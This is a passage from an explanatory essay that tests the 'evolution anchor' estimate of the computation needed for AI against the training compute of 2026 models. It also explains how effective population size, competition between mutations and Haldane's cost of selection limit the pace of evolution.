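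Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this estimate. They assumed that a joule of sunlight falling on the Earth produces less computation, on average, than a joule used by a person, since the air reflects or absorbs about half of the sunlight before it reaches the ground. They therefore converted energy into FLOP at human efficiency and treated the result as an upper limit. This limit was 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP when they calculated human efficiency from the energy in a person's food, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ when they used the brain's energy consumption alone. Their best guesses were much lower, about 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷.

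These upper limits are hard to reproduce. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight, 4 × 10³³ joules, would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than a million times Ahuja and Schmidt's figure of 6 × 10⁴⁰. They do not explain the gap, so it would be unwise to treat their figure as a ceiling.

Starting from food instead of sunlight gives a more useful check. Today's primary production of about 250 billion tonnes of carbon a year stores roughly 10²² joules. Over a billion years that makes 10³¹ joules, enough for 5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP at the human brain's efficiency. If animals ate 1% of it and used 1% of what they ate to run their nervous systems, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, close to Cotra's 10⁴¹. Both percentages are guesses, and a worm's neurons may be much less efficient than a person's, but the calculation shows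 that Cotra's figure is at least plausible for nervous systems.

### Counting molecules and genes

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose objected that neurons are the wrong thing to simulate, since evolution changes DNA and DNA acts through molecules. The blogger argued that a true upper limit must therefore cover every atom, and multiplied 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, then by a million to account for other organisms and their surroundings. At 1 FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

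Ahuja and Schmidt think that 1 FLOP per atom per second is far too little, because atoms affect one another and the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so simulating one second takes about 10¹⁵ steps, which alone would raise the total to 10⁷⁵. The factor of a million is also arbitrary. Ten billion people weigh about 7 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and a million times that is only about 1/2,000 of the mass of the ocean.

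Evolution's computation can also be estimated by counting transcription, in which the enzyme RNA polymerase moves along DNA and copies it into RNA one base at a time. Landenmark and colleagues, who estimated the total DNA in the biosphere, treated each base copied as one operation and used a rate of 18 to 42 bases a second. At 30 a second for each of the world's 5 × 10³⁷ base pairs, life performs about 10³⁹ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to about 10⁵⁵ operations.

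This assumes that a polymerase is working on every base pair in the world at once, which is impossible because each enzyme covers dozens of bases. A fast-growing bacterium might have 2,000 polymerases each working at 50 bases a second, or 100,000 operations a second. With 10³⁰ such cells, the total over the same period would be 10⁵¹. The real number is lower still, since most bacteria live underground and do very little, but it could easily exceed the neural total by several orders of magnitude.

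The rival totals are as follows, with Shulman and Bostrom's range in its corrected form:

| What counts as computation | Total FLOP or operations |
|---|---|
| Sunlight at the efficiency of a human body or brain, as published | 2 to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Nervous systems, one operation per synapse per second | 10⁴¹ |
| Nervous systems, simulated neuron by neuron | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Sunlight at the Landauer limit, after deductions | 10⁴⁵ |
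| Transcription, all DNA at once | 10⁵⁵ |
| Every atom, one operation per second | 10⁶⁰ |

These figures disagree because a natural process has no fixed number of operations. The number depends on how much detail the person doing the calculation wants to keep. For example, anyone who knows the speed and angle of a cricket ball in flight can work out roughly where it will land with a handful of multiplications. Following each of the ball's 10²⁵ atoms in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second would take 10⁴⁰ operations for every second of flight, about a tenth of what Cotra's method gives for all animals over 600 million years.

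Nobody knows the least computation a programmer would need to rerun evolution while keeping everything selection depended on. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution did from the computation people would need to imitate it, and note that critics often confuse the two. The imitation could take much more computation than the original, as with the cricket ball, or much less if most of the detail turns out not to matter. There may be no right answer to how much computation evolution itself did, only different conventions for counting it.

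### The cost of an environment

Rerunning evolution would require simulating a world for the neurons to respond to, and Cotra's total leaves this out. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares the problem to training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network.

Sempere offered two reference points for the computation needed to simulate an environment. Hardware for the video game Minecraft runs at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a weather-forecasting supercomputer runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. These are speeds, so they must be multiplied by a length of time before they can be added to the anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied the Minecraft speed by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed of an older weather computer by the same time to get 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.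 Over the same 10¹⁶ seconds, Sempere's supercomputer would add 6 × 10³² FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the anchor.

The result for the older weather computer is too high because its simulation runs faster than real time. It simulates a day of the atmosphere in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so each simulated second takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which happens to be about the same as Minecraft.

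The important quantity is the computation needed to simulate each animal's surroundings, and neither of Sempere's examples measures it. One copy of Minecraft is a world for a few players, and global weather models cannot represent anything much smaller than a few kilometres across, whereas a soil nematode lives in a film of water between grains of earth. If simulating the nematode's surroundings took as much computation as simulating its nervous system, the anchor would only double. If each of the 10²¹ animals needed a world that took as much computation as Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸.

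*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin (linkpost)*, a review of Cotra's report, adds two more requirements. The simulated brains need bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect them to the world, and the search needs a space of possible designs that includes something like a brain. Lin says researchers do not know how to specify such a space so that a computer could search it efficiently. Brains have complicated wiring that runs both forwards and backwards and changes during life. If the programmer's space contains no design capable of general intelligence, no amount of computation will find one. This seems a more serious problem than the computation needed to simulate scenery, because a few more orders of magnitude of computation would not fix it.

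Shulman and Bostrom had already replied to the worry about environments by arguing that a test of ability need not last an animal's whole life or take place in a realistic world. AI programs often learn in very abstract settings, such as simple games or sets of mathematical statements. A setting designed to reward reasoning might produce it sooner than a copy of nature, where much of selection favoured fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. One commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* guessed that improvements to the simulation could reduce the computation needed by six orders of magnitude.

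The reply is plausible, but it changes the question. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. They found that once they assumed a smaller planet, fewer animals and a shorter history, they were guessing what a different process might do rather than measuring what evolution had done. A simple world may well be enough, but we can't show that from the history of life.

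### The anchor compared with AI in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced what AI could do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders had assumed far more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A commenter there guesses that the largest Claude models may have used around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

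The evolution anchor is 15 orders of magnitude higher. On Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform 10²⁶ FLOP every ten seconds.

The anchor looks far too high as a central estimate of the computation needed to train a powerful AI. The models of 2026 were trained with an amount of computation three of Cotra's standard deviations below the anchor's centre. They have not yet met her definition of transformative AI, which requires changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But even if meeting it took a thousand times more computation than they used, the anchor would still be 12 orders of magnitude too high.

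Better algorithms do not explain the gap between the anchor's 10⁴¹ and 10²⁶. The anchor applied to the algorithms of 2020, and the forecast built on it assumed that the requirement would halve every two years, reaching about 10⁴⁰ by 2026. Even if algorithms had become three times as efficient every year, the requirement would have fallen only to about 10³⁸. To reach 10²⁶ in those six years, algorithms would have had to improve about 300-fold every year.

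None of this shows that evolution did less computing than Cotra thought. Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, and evolution had to produce animals capable of language before any such text could exist. Training on human writing therefore builds on the results of evolution's search, and on thousands of years of human discovery, rather than repeating them.

Cotra also had an anchor for that comparison, the lifetime anchor. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to a median of about 10²⁸, because AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets and because nobody had yet built a transformative AI with less computation. She was still sceptical of the anchor. The Claude models of 2026 fall between the two figures, so the lifetime anchor is a much better guide to them than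 the evolution anchor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In the review *Bio Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander finds two of Yudkowsky's arguments the most persuasive. One is that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all. The other is that AI advances through unpredictable changes of method, so nobody can work out what a future method will require from what methods required in 2020. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did. Carl Shulman replied that new methods tend to follow soon after the hardware that makes them practical, so it is still reasonable to track computation.

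Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error in Cotra's forecast, but the evolution anchor contributed little to it because it carried only a tenth of the weight. Alexander's retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds her forecast of the 2050s no longer plausible. According to a passage from it quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she predicted spending and hardware prices well, and the error came from algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year instead of 30%.

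By 2022 Cotra had moved her central date to 2040. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance to the near-complete automation of AI research by the end of that year, according to a summary of her post on Planned Obsolescence. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her new forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

The anchor may still work as an upper bound, which is how many people used it. Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution in full would probably produce something as intelligent as a person. The blog Cold Takes treated the anchor as an extreme milestone that might become affordable this century. The Claude models are consistent with the claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough, but they don't confirm it, because they did not have to evolve from scratch. The environment could add to the computation needed, and Lin's missing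 space of designs could make the search fail however much computation it used. Erdil would allow up to six more orders of magnitude in case evolution on Earth was lucky.

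## Effective population size and the diminishing returns of large populations

A population a million times larger adapts less than a million times faster, and in some conditions only two or three times faster. One reason is that drift and selection depend on the effective population size *N*e, which is usually far smaller than the number of individuals alive. Another is that beneficial mutations in a large population compete with one another. Counts of organisms and of computation don't reflect these diminishing returns, because they treat each extra animal as extra search.

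### Estimating effective size from DNA

Biologists usually estimate *N*e from genetic diversity, π, which is the fraction of DNA bases that differ between two copies of the genome picked at random from a population. Any two copies of a stretch of DNA descend from a single ancestral copy, and they differ wherever a mutation has occurred in either line since then. In an idealised population of *N*e individuals with two copies of each gene, any two copies have a 1 in 2*N*e chance of coming from the same copy in the previous generation. Their common ancestor therefore lived 2*N*e generations ago on average. The two lines of descent together cover 4*N*e generations, each with a chance μ of a mutation at any given base, so for neutral DNA:

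π ≈ 4*N*eμ

Bacteria carry only one copy of their genome, so *N*e is π/2μ, the version used in *Elevated rates and biased spectra of mutations*.

For humans, Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, notes that two copies of the genome differ at several million of its 3 billion bases. If the number is 3 million, π is 0.001. The human mutation rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per base per generation, which gives:

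*N*e ≈ 0.001 ÷ (4 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 21,000

This agrees with Lewin and Eyre‐Walker's figure of roughly 20,000. Many textbooks give 10,000, which is based on an older estimate of the mutation rate that was about twice as high.

The same method gives surprisingly small effective sizes for some of the most abundant species on Earth. *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox* puts the population of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* at more than 10¹⁴ and its diversity at about 0.01. With a mutation rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, its effective size is a little under a million. Filatov and Kirkpatrick (2024), in *How does evolution work in superabundant microbes?*, give figures for two kinds of ocean plankton, the alga *Gephyrocapsa huxleyi* and the cyanobacterium *Prochlorococcus*. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*,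 put the effective size of one large group of *Prochlorococcus* at 1.68 × 10⁷.

| Species | Number alive | Effective size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| *Drosophila simulans* | over 10¹⁴ | about 10⁶ | over 10⁸ |
| *Gephyrocapsa huxleyi* | 10²² | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| *Prochlorococcus* | 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10²⁰ |

Filatov and Kirkpatrick point out that half a litre of seawater can hold as many cells as the effective population size of these plankton. The estimates are rough. *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture* gives 1.5 × 10⁹ for *Prochlorococcus*, about 90 times Zhang and colleagues' figure, and 10⁶ to 10⁹ for most bacteria. The gut bacterium *E. coli* is far rarer than *Prochlorococcus*, yet *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists its effective size as 4 × 10⁸.

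### Lewontin's paradox

In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that diversity differs far less between species than population size does, which biologists now call Lewontin's paradox. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* (Buffalo 2021) measured this across 172 kinds of animal. Buffalo estimated each species' population by multiplying the area of its range by the population density typical of animals its size. These estimates are crude (the one for the Eurasian lynx is about a hundred times too high), but population size varied over 12 orders of magnitude and diversity over only three, a gap far larger than the errors. Diversity rose by about 13% for each tenfold increase in population size, whereas the formula for π predicts a tenfold rise until diversity nears its maximum of 75%, the level at which two sequences match only by chance.

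Part of the gap arises within a single generation, because some individuals leave many offspring and others leave none. Buffalo cites surveys in which the effective size over short periods averages about a tenth of the number alive. The ratio can be as low as a millionth in Pacific oysters, which release huge numbers of eggs that nearly all die as larvae. For most species, though, a factor of ten explains little of the paradox.

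Selection can also reduce diversity in DNA that has no effect on fitness. When a beneficial variant sweeps through a population, the DNA on either side spreads with it and replaces other variants there. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the neutral variants next to it. Biologists call both effects linked selection. Because sweeps should be more frequent in larger populations, linked selection seemed a promising solution to the paradox.

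Buffalo tested this by calculating how much diversity each species would have if its effective size equalled its actual numbers and linked selection were as strong as in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, where it is known to be strong. Linked selection made a large difference only in species with more than about 10 million individuals. For species with between 10,000 and 10 million, the calculation still predicted far more diversity than they have. Making selection ten times stronger did not help, because it made the predictions for the most abundant species much too low. Buffalo concluded that past changes in population size probably matter most.

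Population crashes have a lasting effect because *N*e depends on the harmonic mean of the population's size over time, and small values dominate a harmonic mean. Suppose a population has a million members for nine generations out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth. Its average size is about 900,000, but its effective size is about 9,900. Booms matter much less. *High germline mutation rates, but not extreme population outbreaks, influence genetic diversity* reports that population outbreaks of a coral-eating starfish have had little influence on its genetic diversity.

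Later work supports Buffalo's view that linked selection is common but too weak to resolve the paradox. Pedersen, Bergman and colleagues (2026), in *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity*, compared 178 primate species. Parts of the genome with little recombination, where linked selection is strongest, had on average 40% less diversity than parts with a lot. The difference grew by only 2.68% for each doubling of effective size. *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* simulated fruit flies and found that selection favouring different variants in different seasons roughly halved the effective size. The way researchers measure diversity may also explain some of the paradox. Roberts and Josephs (2025), in *k-mer-based diversity scales with population size proxies more than nucleotide diversity*, counted short strings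 of DNA in plants instead of comparing each plant with a reference genome. Diversity measured this way rose more steeply with population size.

The case for crashes is indirect, since Buffalo reached it mainly by ruling out linked selection. Filatov and Kirkpatrick doubt that a worldwide plankton species ever fell to 10 million cells. They suggest that the true effective size of such species is so large that selection acts on nearly every mutation, even those that are almost harmless. Hardly any DNA would then be neutral, and π would greatly underestimate *N*e. They acknowledge that plankton show no strong preference among the different codons for the same amino acid, which such sensitive selection would be expected to produce. Crashes are probably the best explanation for animals, but the question remains unsettled for plankton.

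### The benefits of a large population

A larger population produces more mutations each generation. In humans, a particular change to one base has a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per genome copy per generation, a third of the base's mutation rate. In a population of 20,000 people, with 40,000 copies of the genome, that change occurs about once in 6,250 generations, or 156,000 years. Among 8 billion people, it occurs about 64 times per generation. In *G. huxleyi*, if each cell divides once a week, every base in the genome mutates hundreds of billions of times a day across the ocean.

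Selection can also act on smaller advantages in a larger population, because drift is weaker. The usual threshold is an advantage (*s*) of 1/*N*e. Kimura set a stricter one, requiring *N*e × *s* to be at least two, which in humans means an advantage of at least one in 10,000.

These two benefits depend on population size over different periods. The supply of mutations depends on how many individuals are alive now, whereas the *N*e calculated from diversity reflects a long history. In a constant population of a million fruit flies, a particular mutation would occur about once in 500 generations, or 50 years at ten generations a year. But flies evolved resistance to insecticides within decades, and the same resistance mutations arose several times independently. This is plausible only if the population was much larger at the time than its diversity suggests. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits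 to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, argue that no single effective size can describe both the fate of new, rare variants and the diversity accumulated over a long time.

### Competition between beneficial mutations

In asexual organisms, beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine in one descendant. If two such mutations are spreading at once, one lineage must eventually displace the other, whose mutation is lost. Desai and Fisher's *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* calculates how much this slows adaptation.

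In a small population, beneficial mutations are rare enough that each spreads before the next one appears. Let *U*b be the chance that a new individual carries a new beneficial mutation, and let each such mutation have an advantage *s*. The population produces *NU*b of them per generation, and in Desai and Fisher's model each has a chance *s* of escaping early loss. Since each success raises average fitness by *s*, the rate at which fitness rises is:

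*v* = *NU*b*s*²

Doubling the population doubles the speed of adaptation only while *NU*b is well below 1/ln(*Ns*). Above that point, new beneficial mutations become established before earlier ones have finished spreading, so the population becomes a mixture of lines carrying different numbers of them. Nearly all new beneficial mutations then arise in lines that will soon die out. Those that survive arise in the few fittest individuals, which already carry several more beneficial mutations than average.

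A larger population helps in this situation only because the leading line takes longer to grow until it makes up most of the population, which gives it more time to acquire further improvements. But the line grows exponentially, so a population ten times larger delays this only slightly. The rate at which fitness rises becomes approximately:

*v* ≈ 2*s*² ln(*Ns*) ÷ [ln(*s*/*U*b)]²

Laboratory yeast has values of roughly *s* = 0.01 and *U*b = 10⁻⁵, according to Weissman and Hallatschek (2013), in *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes*. With those values, the two formulas give these rates of adaptive substitution (*v* divided by *s*):

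| Population size | If mutations did not compete | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1 in 10,000 generations | 1 in 10,000 generations |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10 generations | 1 in 260 generations |
| 10⁹ | 100 per generation | 1 in 150 generations |
| 10¹² | 100,000 per generation | 1 in 100 generations |

Increasing a population from a million individuals to a trillion makes adaptation only 2.5 times faster. The formula leaves out harmful mutations and gives every beneficial mutation the same advantage. A larger population is more likely to produce the occasional mutation with an unusually large benefit, so its adaptation may speed up somewhat more than the table implies, though nowhere near a millionfold.

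### The limit in sexual populations

Sex relaxes this limit through recombination by crossovers, in which the two parental copies of a chromosome swap sections. Crossovers seldom separate sites that are close together, so neighbouring mutations still compete. Geneticists measure this genetic distance in centimorgans (hundredths of a Morgan). A crossover separates two sites one centimorgan apart in about 1% of eggs or sperm.

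Weissman and Barton calculated how much competition remains. Let λ₀ be the number of adaptive substitutions per Morgan per generation that would occur if mutations did not interfere with one another. The actual number, λ, is approximately:

λ = λ₀ ÷ (1 + 2λ₀)

Interference prevents only about a sixth of the substitutions when λ₀ is 0.1, but 95% of them when λ₀ is 10. λ cannot exceed one half, or one substitution per centimorgan every 200 generations, however large λ₀ becomes. This limit does not depend on population size or the strength of selection, because stronger selection makes each sweep affect a longer stretch of chromosome but for a shorter time.

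In simulations, λ kept rising slowly above the simple limit of one half, and Weissman and Hallatschek later found a formula for that range. For a population of 10 million in which λ₀ is 100,000, it gives a λ of about 4.6. Even that enormous supply of mutations raises λ to only about nine times the simple limit.

The human genetic map is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so the simple limit allows about 17 adaptive substitutions per generation. Over the roughly 240,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, that adds up to about 4 million.

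Actual rates can be far below the limit, because a population may produce too few beneficial mutations to approach it. For example, *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulates a case with 20,000 people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a new beneficial mutation per person, and an advantage of 0.1% for each mutation. This gives 20 beneficial mutations per generation, each with about a 0.2% chance of spreading through the population. The result is one adaptive substitution every 25 generations, which is less than 1/400 of the limit, or about 10,000 substitutions since the split from chimpanzees. The inputs are guesses, but humans would approach the limit of 17 per generation only if those guesses were far too low. In the same simulations, harmful mutations slow adaptation further, though only modestly.

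Weissman and Barton also assumed that beneficial mutations never run out, which is unlikely in a species already well suited to its surroundings. A species can also lose only so many offspring to selection, which sets a separate limit.

Fruit flies are also well below the limit, despite their large populations. Buffalo estimates about 0.0023 adaptive substitutions per generation in *D. melanogaster*. The species' genetic map averages about 150 centimorgans across the sexes, which would allow 0.75 per generation, over 300 times as many. Interference could still be strong in parts of the genome where beneficial mutations cluster or crossovers are rare.

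### Changes that need several mutations

Population size matters much more when an improvement needs two or more mutations together. Suppose two particular base changes give a 1% advantage together but neither has any effect alone. In a population of 20,000 people, one of the changes will usually have to spread to everyone by luck before the other occurs in the same genome. These people carry 40,000 copies of the genome. A neutral mutation can occur in any of them and then has a 1 in 40,000 chance of spreading to everyone, so the population size cancels out. A particular neutral change therefore spreads to everyone at the rate at which it occurs in a single copy, 4 × 10⁻⁹ per generation.

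Since either change can come first, the average wait is about 125 million generations, or 3 billion years. The other change then takes only about 300,000 more generations, because it arises every 6,250 generations and succeeds one time in fifty. If each change on its own reduced fitness by 0.1%, neither would have a realistic chance of taking over. The second would have to arise among the few carriers of the first before they died out, which would make the wait about 300 times longer.

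*G. huxleyi* would hardly have to wait for two particular base changes to occur together. Each has a chance of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per division, so both occur in the same division with a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. With 10²² cells, this happens nearly 300 times whenever the whole population divides, even if either change alone would be fatal. But if three changes had to occur at once, even this population would wait about 22 million rounds of division, or 400,000 years at one division a week.

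The human figure is the wait for one particular pair of mutations chosen in advance. Many different pairs might have been useful, so the figure does not show that people could never have evolved traits that depend on pairs of mutations. If 10,000 pairs would each have given a similar benefit, one of them would spread about every 12,500 generations in the long run. Nobody knows how many such pairs there are.

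### Independent trials and the distant past

These calculations show roughly how far a count of organisms overstates the number of independent trials. In one round of division, about 3 × 10¹¹ cells of *G. huxleyi* would produce every possible single-base change fifty times, enough on average for a change with a 1% advantage to take hold. The real population is more than 10 billion times larger, and nearly all of the excess only repeats the same single changes. For pairs of changes that must occur together, the population is only about six times larger than it needs to be. Very large populations therefore add little to the search for simple improvements, but they may be the only ones that can find some of the difficult ones.

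Repeated mutations add to the overstatement. A mutation that is useless to a species this week will still be useless next week unless the environment or the rest of the genome has changed. Most of the 10³⁹ or more cells that have ever lived probably just repeated earlier trials. An exact correction would require knowing how often conditions changed enough to make an old mutation worth trying again, and no record of that exists.

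Replacing the number of organisms with *N*e would also be wrong, because *N*e measures drift, not the number of mutations that arise in a population. It also describes only the fairly recent past. Two copies of a human gene have a common ancestor about 40,000 generations back on average, or roughly a million years ago, so human diversity reveals little about much earlier times. In *Prochlorococcus*, the average is 17 million generations, which is less than 50,000 years if the cells divide once a day.

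Zhang and colleagues looked further back by comparing mutations that swap an amino acid for a chemically different one, which are usually more harmful, with mutations that swap it for a similar one. In their simulations, the more harmful kind became relatively more common only when the effective size fell to between 10,000 and 100,000 or lower. The genomes of living *Prochlorococcus*, now the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the ocean, show such an excess, dating from the Snowball Earth glaciations more than 600 million years ago. Its ancestors seem to have had an effective size then about as small as that of humans today, or at most several times larger. They lost many genes at that time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to drift, not selection.

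Living primates offer some guide to the effective population size of the human line over the last few tens of millions of years. Pedersen and colleagues estimate effective sizes from 3,904 in the mantled howler monkey to 287,675 in the white-nosed saki. Our earlier ancestors were smaller animals, and before that single cells, whose effective sizes could have been anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions. The smallest advantage that selection could act on when nervous systems first evolved is therefore uncertain by about five orders of magnitude.

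## Limits set by the number of deaths selection can use

For one gene variant to replace another, carriers of the old variant must leave fewer descendants than carriers of the new one, by dying young or having fewer offspring, until the old variant is gone. A species can bear only so much of either before its numbers fall. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, illustrates this with a population of 10,000 in which nobody can raise more than ten young. A new mutation cannot reach everyone in one generation, because its only carrier would need 10,000 offspring. Even if every carrier raises ten young and all of them inherit the mutation, it takes four generations to spread to the whole population.

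J. B. S. Haldane derived a speed limit for evolution from this constraint in *The cost of natural selection* (1957), reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990).

### Haldane's cost of selection

A selective death is a death that helps change gene frequencies. Births lost to low fertility also count. Suppose a population has *N* individuals, each with one copy of every gene, and a fraction *p* of them carry a beneficial variant. Non-carriers survive to breed at 1 − *s* times the rate of carriers. The (1 − *p*)*N* non-carriers therefore suffer *s*(1 − *p*)*N* more deaths each generation than they would if they had the variant.

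Meanwhile the variant's frequency rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, so a small rise d*p* takes d*p* ÷ *sp*(1 − *p*) generations. Multiplying this time by the deaths per generation cancels both *s* and 1 − *p*. The total for the whole sweep, from a starting frequency *p*₀, is:

selective deaths ÷ *N* = ∫ d*p*/*p* = −ln(*p*₀)

If one individual in 10,000 has the variant at the start, the sweep takes 9.2 selective deaths for every member of the population. The strength of selection hardly affects this total, because an advantage ten times larger causes ten times as many selective deaths per generation but finishes the sweep in a tenth of the time. The total is much lower only when selection is very strong. It falls by nearly 30% if one type is twice as fit as the other, and to about one death for every member of the population if all non-carriers die at once.

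In organisms with two copies of each gene, the cost also depends on how well the new variant works when paired with an old one. Nelson calculates the cost, in multiples of the population size, for three cases:

| Starting frequency | One copy gives the full benefit | One copy gives half the benefit | Both copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 27.6 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 10,000 |
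| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 103 |

The values in the last column are so high because nearly all copies of a rare variant are paired with a copy of the old variant, where they don't benefit their carriers.

Haldane considered a species whose environment changes so that variants selection had kept rare become useful. He thought the number of selective deaths needed for one such variant to replace the existing one would usually be between 10 and 100 times the population size, and he used 30 times as a working figure.

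Selecting several variants together does not reduce the number of deaths required. Haldane gave the example of bacteria in which three useful variants each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000. About one cell in 10¹² has all three by chance, and its descendants could replace all the others in a single sweep. That sweep would require deaths equal to −ln(10⁻¹²), or 27.6, times the population size, exactly three times the 9.2 required for one variant.

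### One substitution every 300 generations

To convert the cost of selection into a speed of evolution, Haldane needed to know how much selection a species can withstand. He defined the intensity of selection as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the best type's survival to the average survival. For example, about 95.5% of babies delivered in one London district survived birth and the first month, compared with 98.5% of those in the range of birth weights with the highest survival. That gives an intensity of 0.03. When the intensity is small, it is roughly the fraction of all offspring lost to selection.

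If a species completes one substitution every *n* generations, and each requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population size, then selective deaths average 30/*n* of the population per generation. Haldane thought that about 0.1 was a reasonable figure for this intensity of selection in ordinary evolution, which gives *n* = 300.

He also calculated that at a faster rate of one substitution every 43 generations, the average individual would have only half the reproductive capacity of the best type. He compared this to the peppered moth, whose dark form spread quickly through polluted parts of England, and noted that selection there was concentrated on a single gene. At one substitution every 7.5 generations, the average would fall to 2% of the best, which he thought a species could hardly survive. He made an exception for species that colonise a place without competitors, such as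 an empty island, where selection might be very intense for a while.

Haldane checked the result against fossils. At one substitution per 300 generations, two species that differ at 1,000 genes would take at least 300,000 generations to separate. This fitted an estimate that mammals took about 500,000 years to form a new species. The test was weak, because nobody knew how many genes differ between related species, and the figure of 10% was a judgement based on little data. He wrote that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

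### The conflict with protein data

In 1968 Kimura, in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, averaged the rates at which haemoglobin and two other proteins had changed in the history of mammals and related animals. In a chain of 100 amino acids, one had changed about every 28 million years. Kimura applied this rate to the whole genome, which he took to be 4 billion base pairs. It takes 300 base pairs to code for 100 amino acids, so the genome has room for about 13 million such chains. After a small allowance for mutations that leave the protein unchanged, he got roughly one substitution every two years across the genome.

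One substitution every two years is two per generation if a generation lasts four years, which is 600 times Haldane's limit. If each substitution required selective deaths equal to 30 times the population size, the intensity of selection would be 60. The best possible individual would then have to leave e⁶⁰ times as many offspring as the average one, or about 10²⁶ times as many.

Kimura concluded that most of these substitutions must be neutral or nearly so, a view that became known as the neutral theory of molecular evolution. A neutral substitution needs no selective deaths. Population size cancels out of the rate, so neutral substitutions accumulate as fast as neutral mutations arise in a single copy of the genome. The historians Dietrich and Aronson note that Kimura wanted biologists to take random drift more seriously than had been fashionable.

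His argument depended on treating the whole genome as if it changed like a protein-coding gene. Crow, in *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution*, pointed out that the conflict with Haldane disappears if mammals have only about 10,000 genes. With one substitution every 300 generations, each codon (the three bases that specify an amino acid) could then change about once in a billion generations. Crow called this the same order of magnitude as the observed rate, although the observed rate was about once in a billion years, not generations.

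Modern gene counts make the conflict much smaller. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, with roughly 450 codons each. At Crow's observed rate and five years to a generation, these genes would undergo one amino-acid substitution about every 22 generations. That is about 14 times Haldane's limit instead of 600 times. The remaining gap matters only if selection drove most of those changes. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, point out that estimates from recent genome comparisons put the adaptive share of substitutions high in some species, which reopens a question the neutral theory had seemed to settle.

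### The individual with every good variant

Haldane and Kimura both compared the average individual with an ideal one that carries the better variant at every gene. In an example that Nelson repeats, 10,000 genes are undergoing substitution, each better variant gives a 1% advantage, and the average individual has the worse variant at 1,000 of them. The average individual's fitness is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the ideal individual, so the ideal individual would have to leave more than 23,000 offspring for each one that the average individual leaves.

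But that individual does not exist, because if each gene independently has a 10% chance of being the worse version, the chance of having no worse versions is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸. The number of worse versions per individual has a standard deviation of only 30, so the luckiest member of a population of a million would still have about 850. That member would need to leave only about 4.4 times as many offspring as the average.

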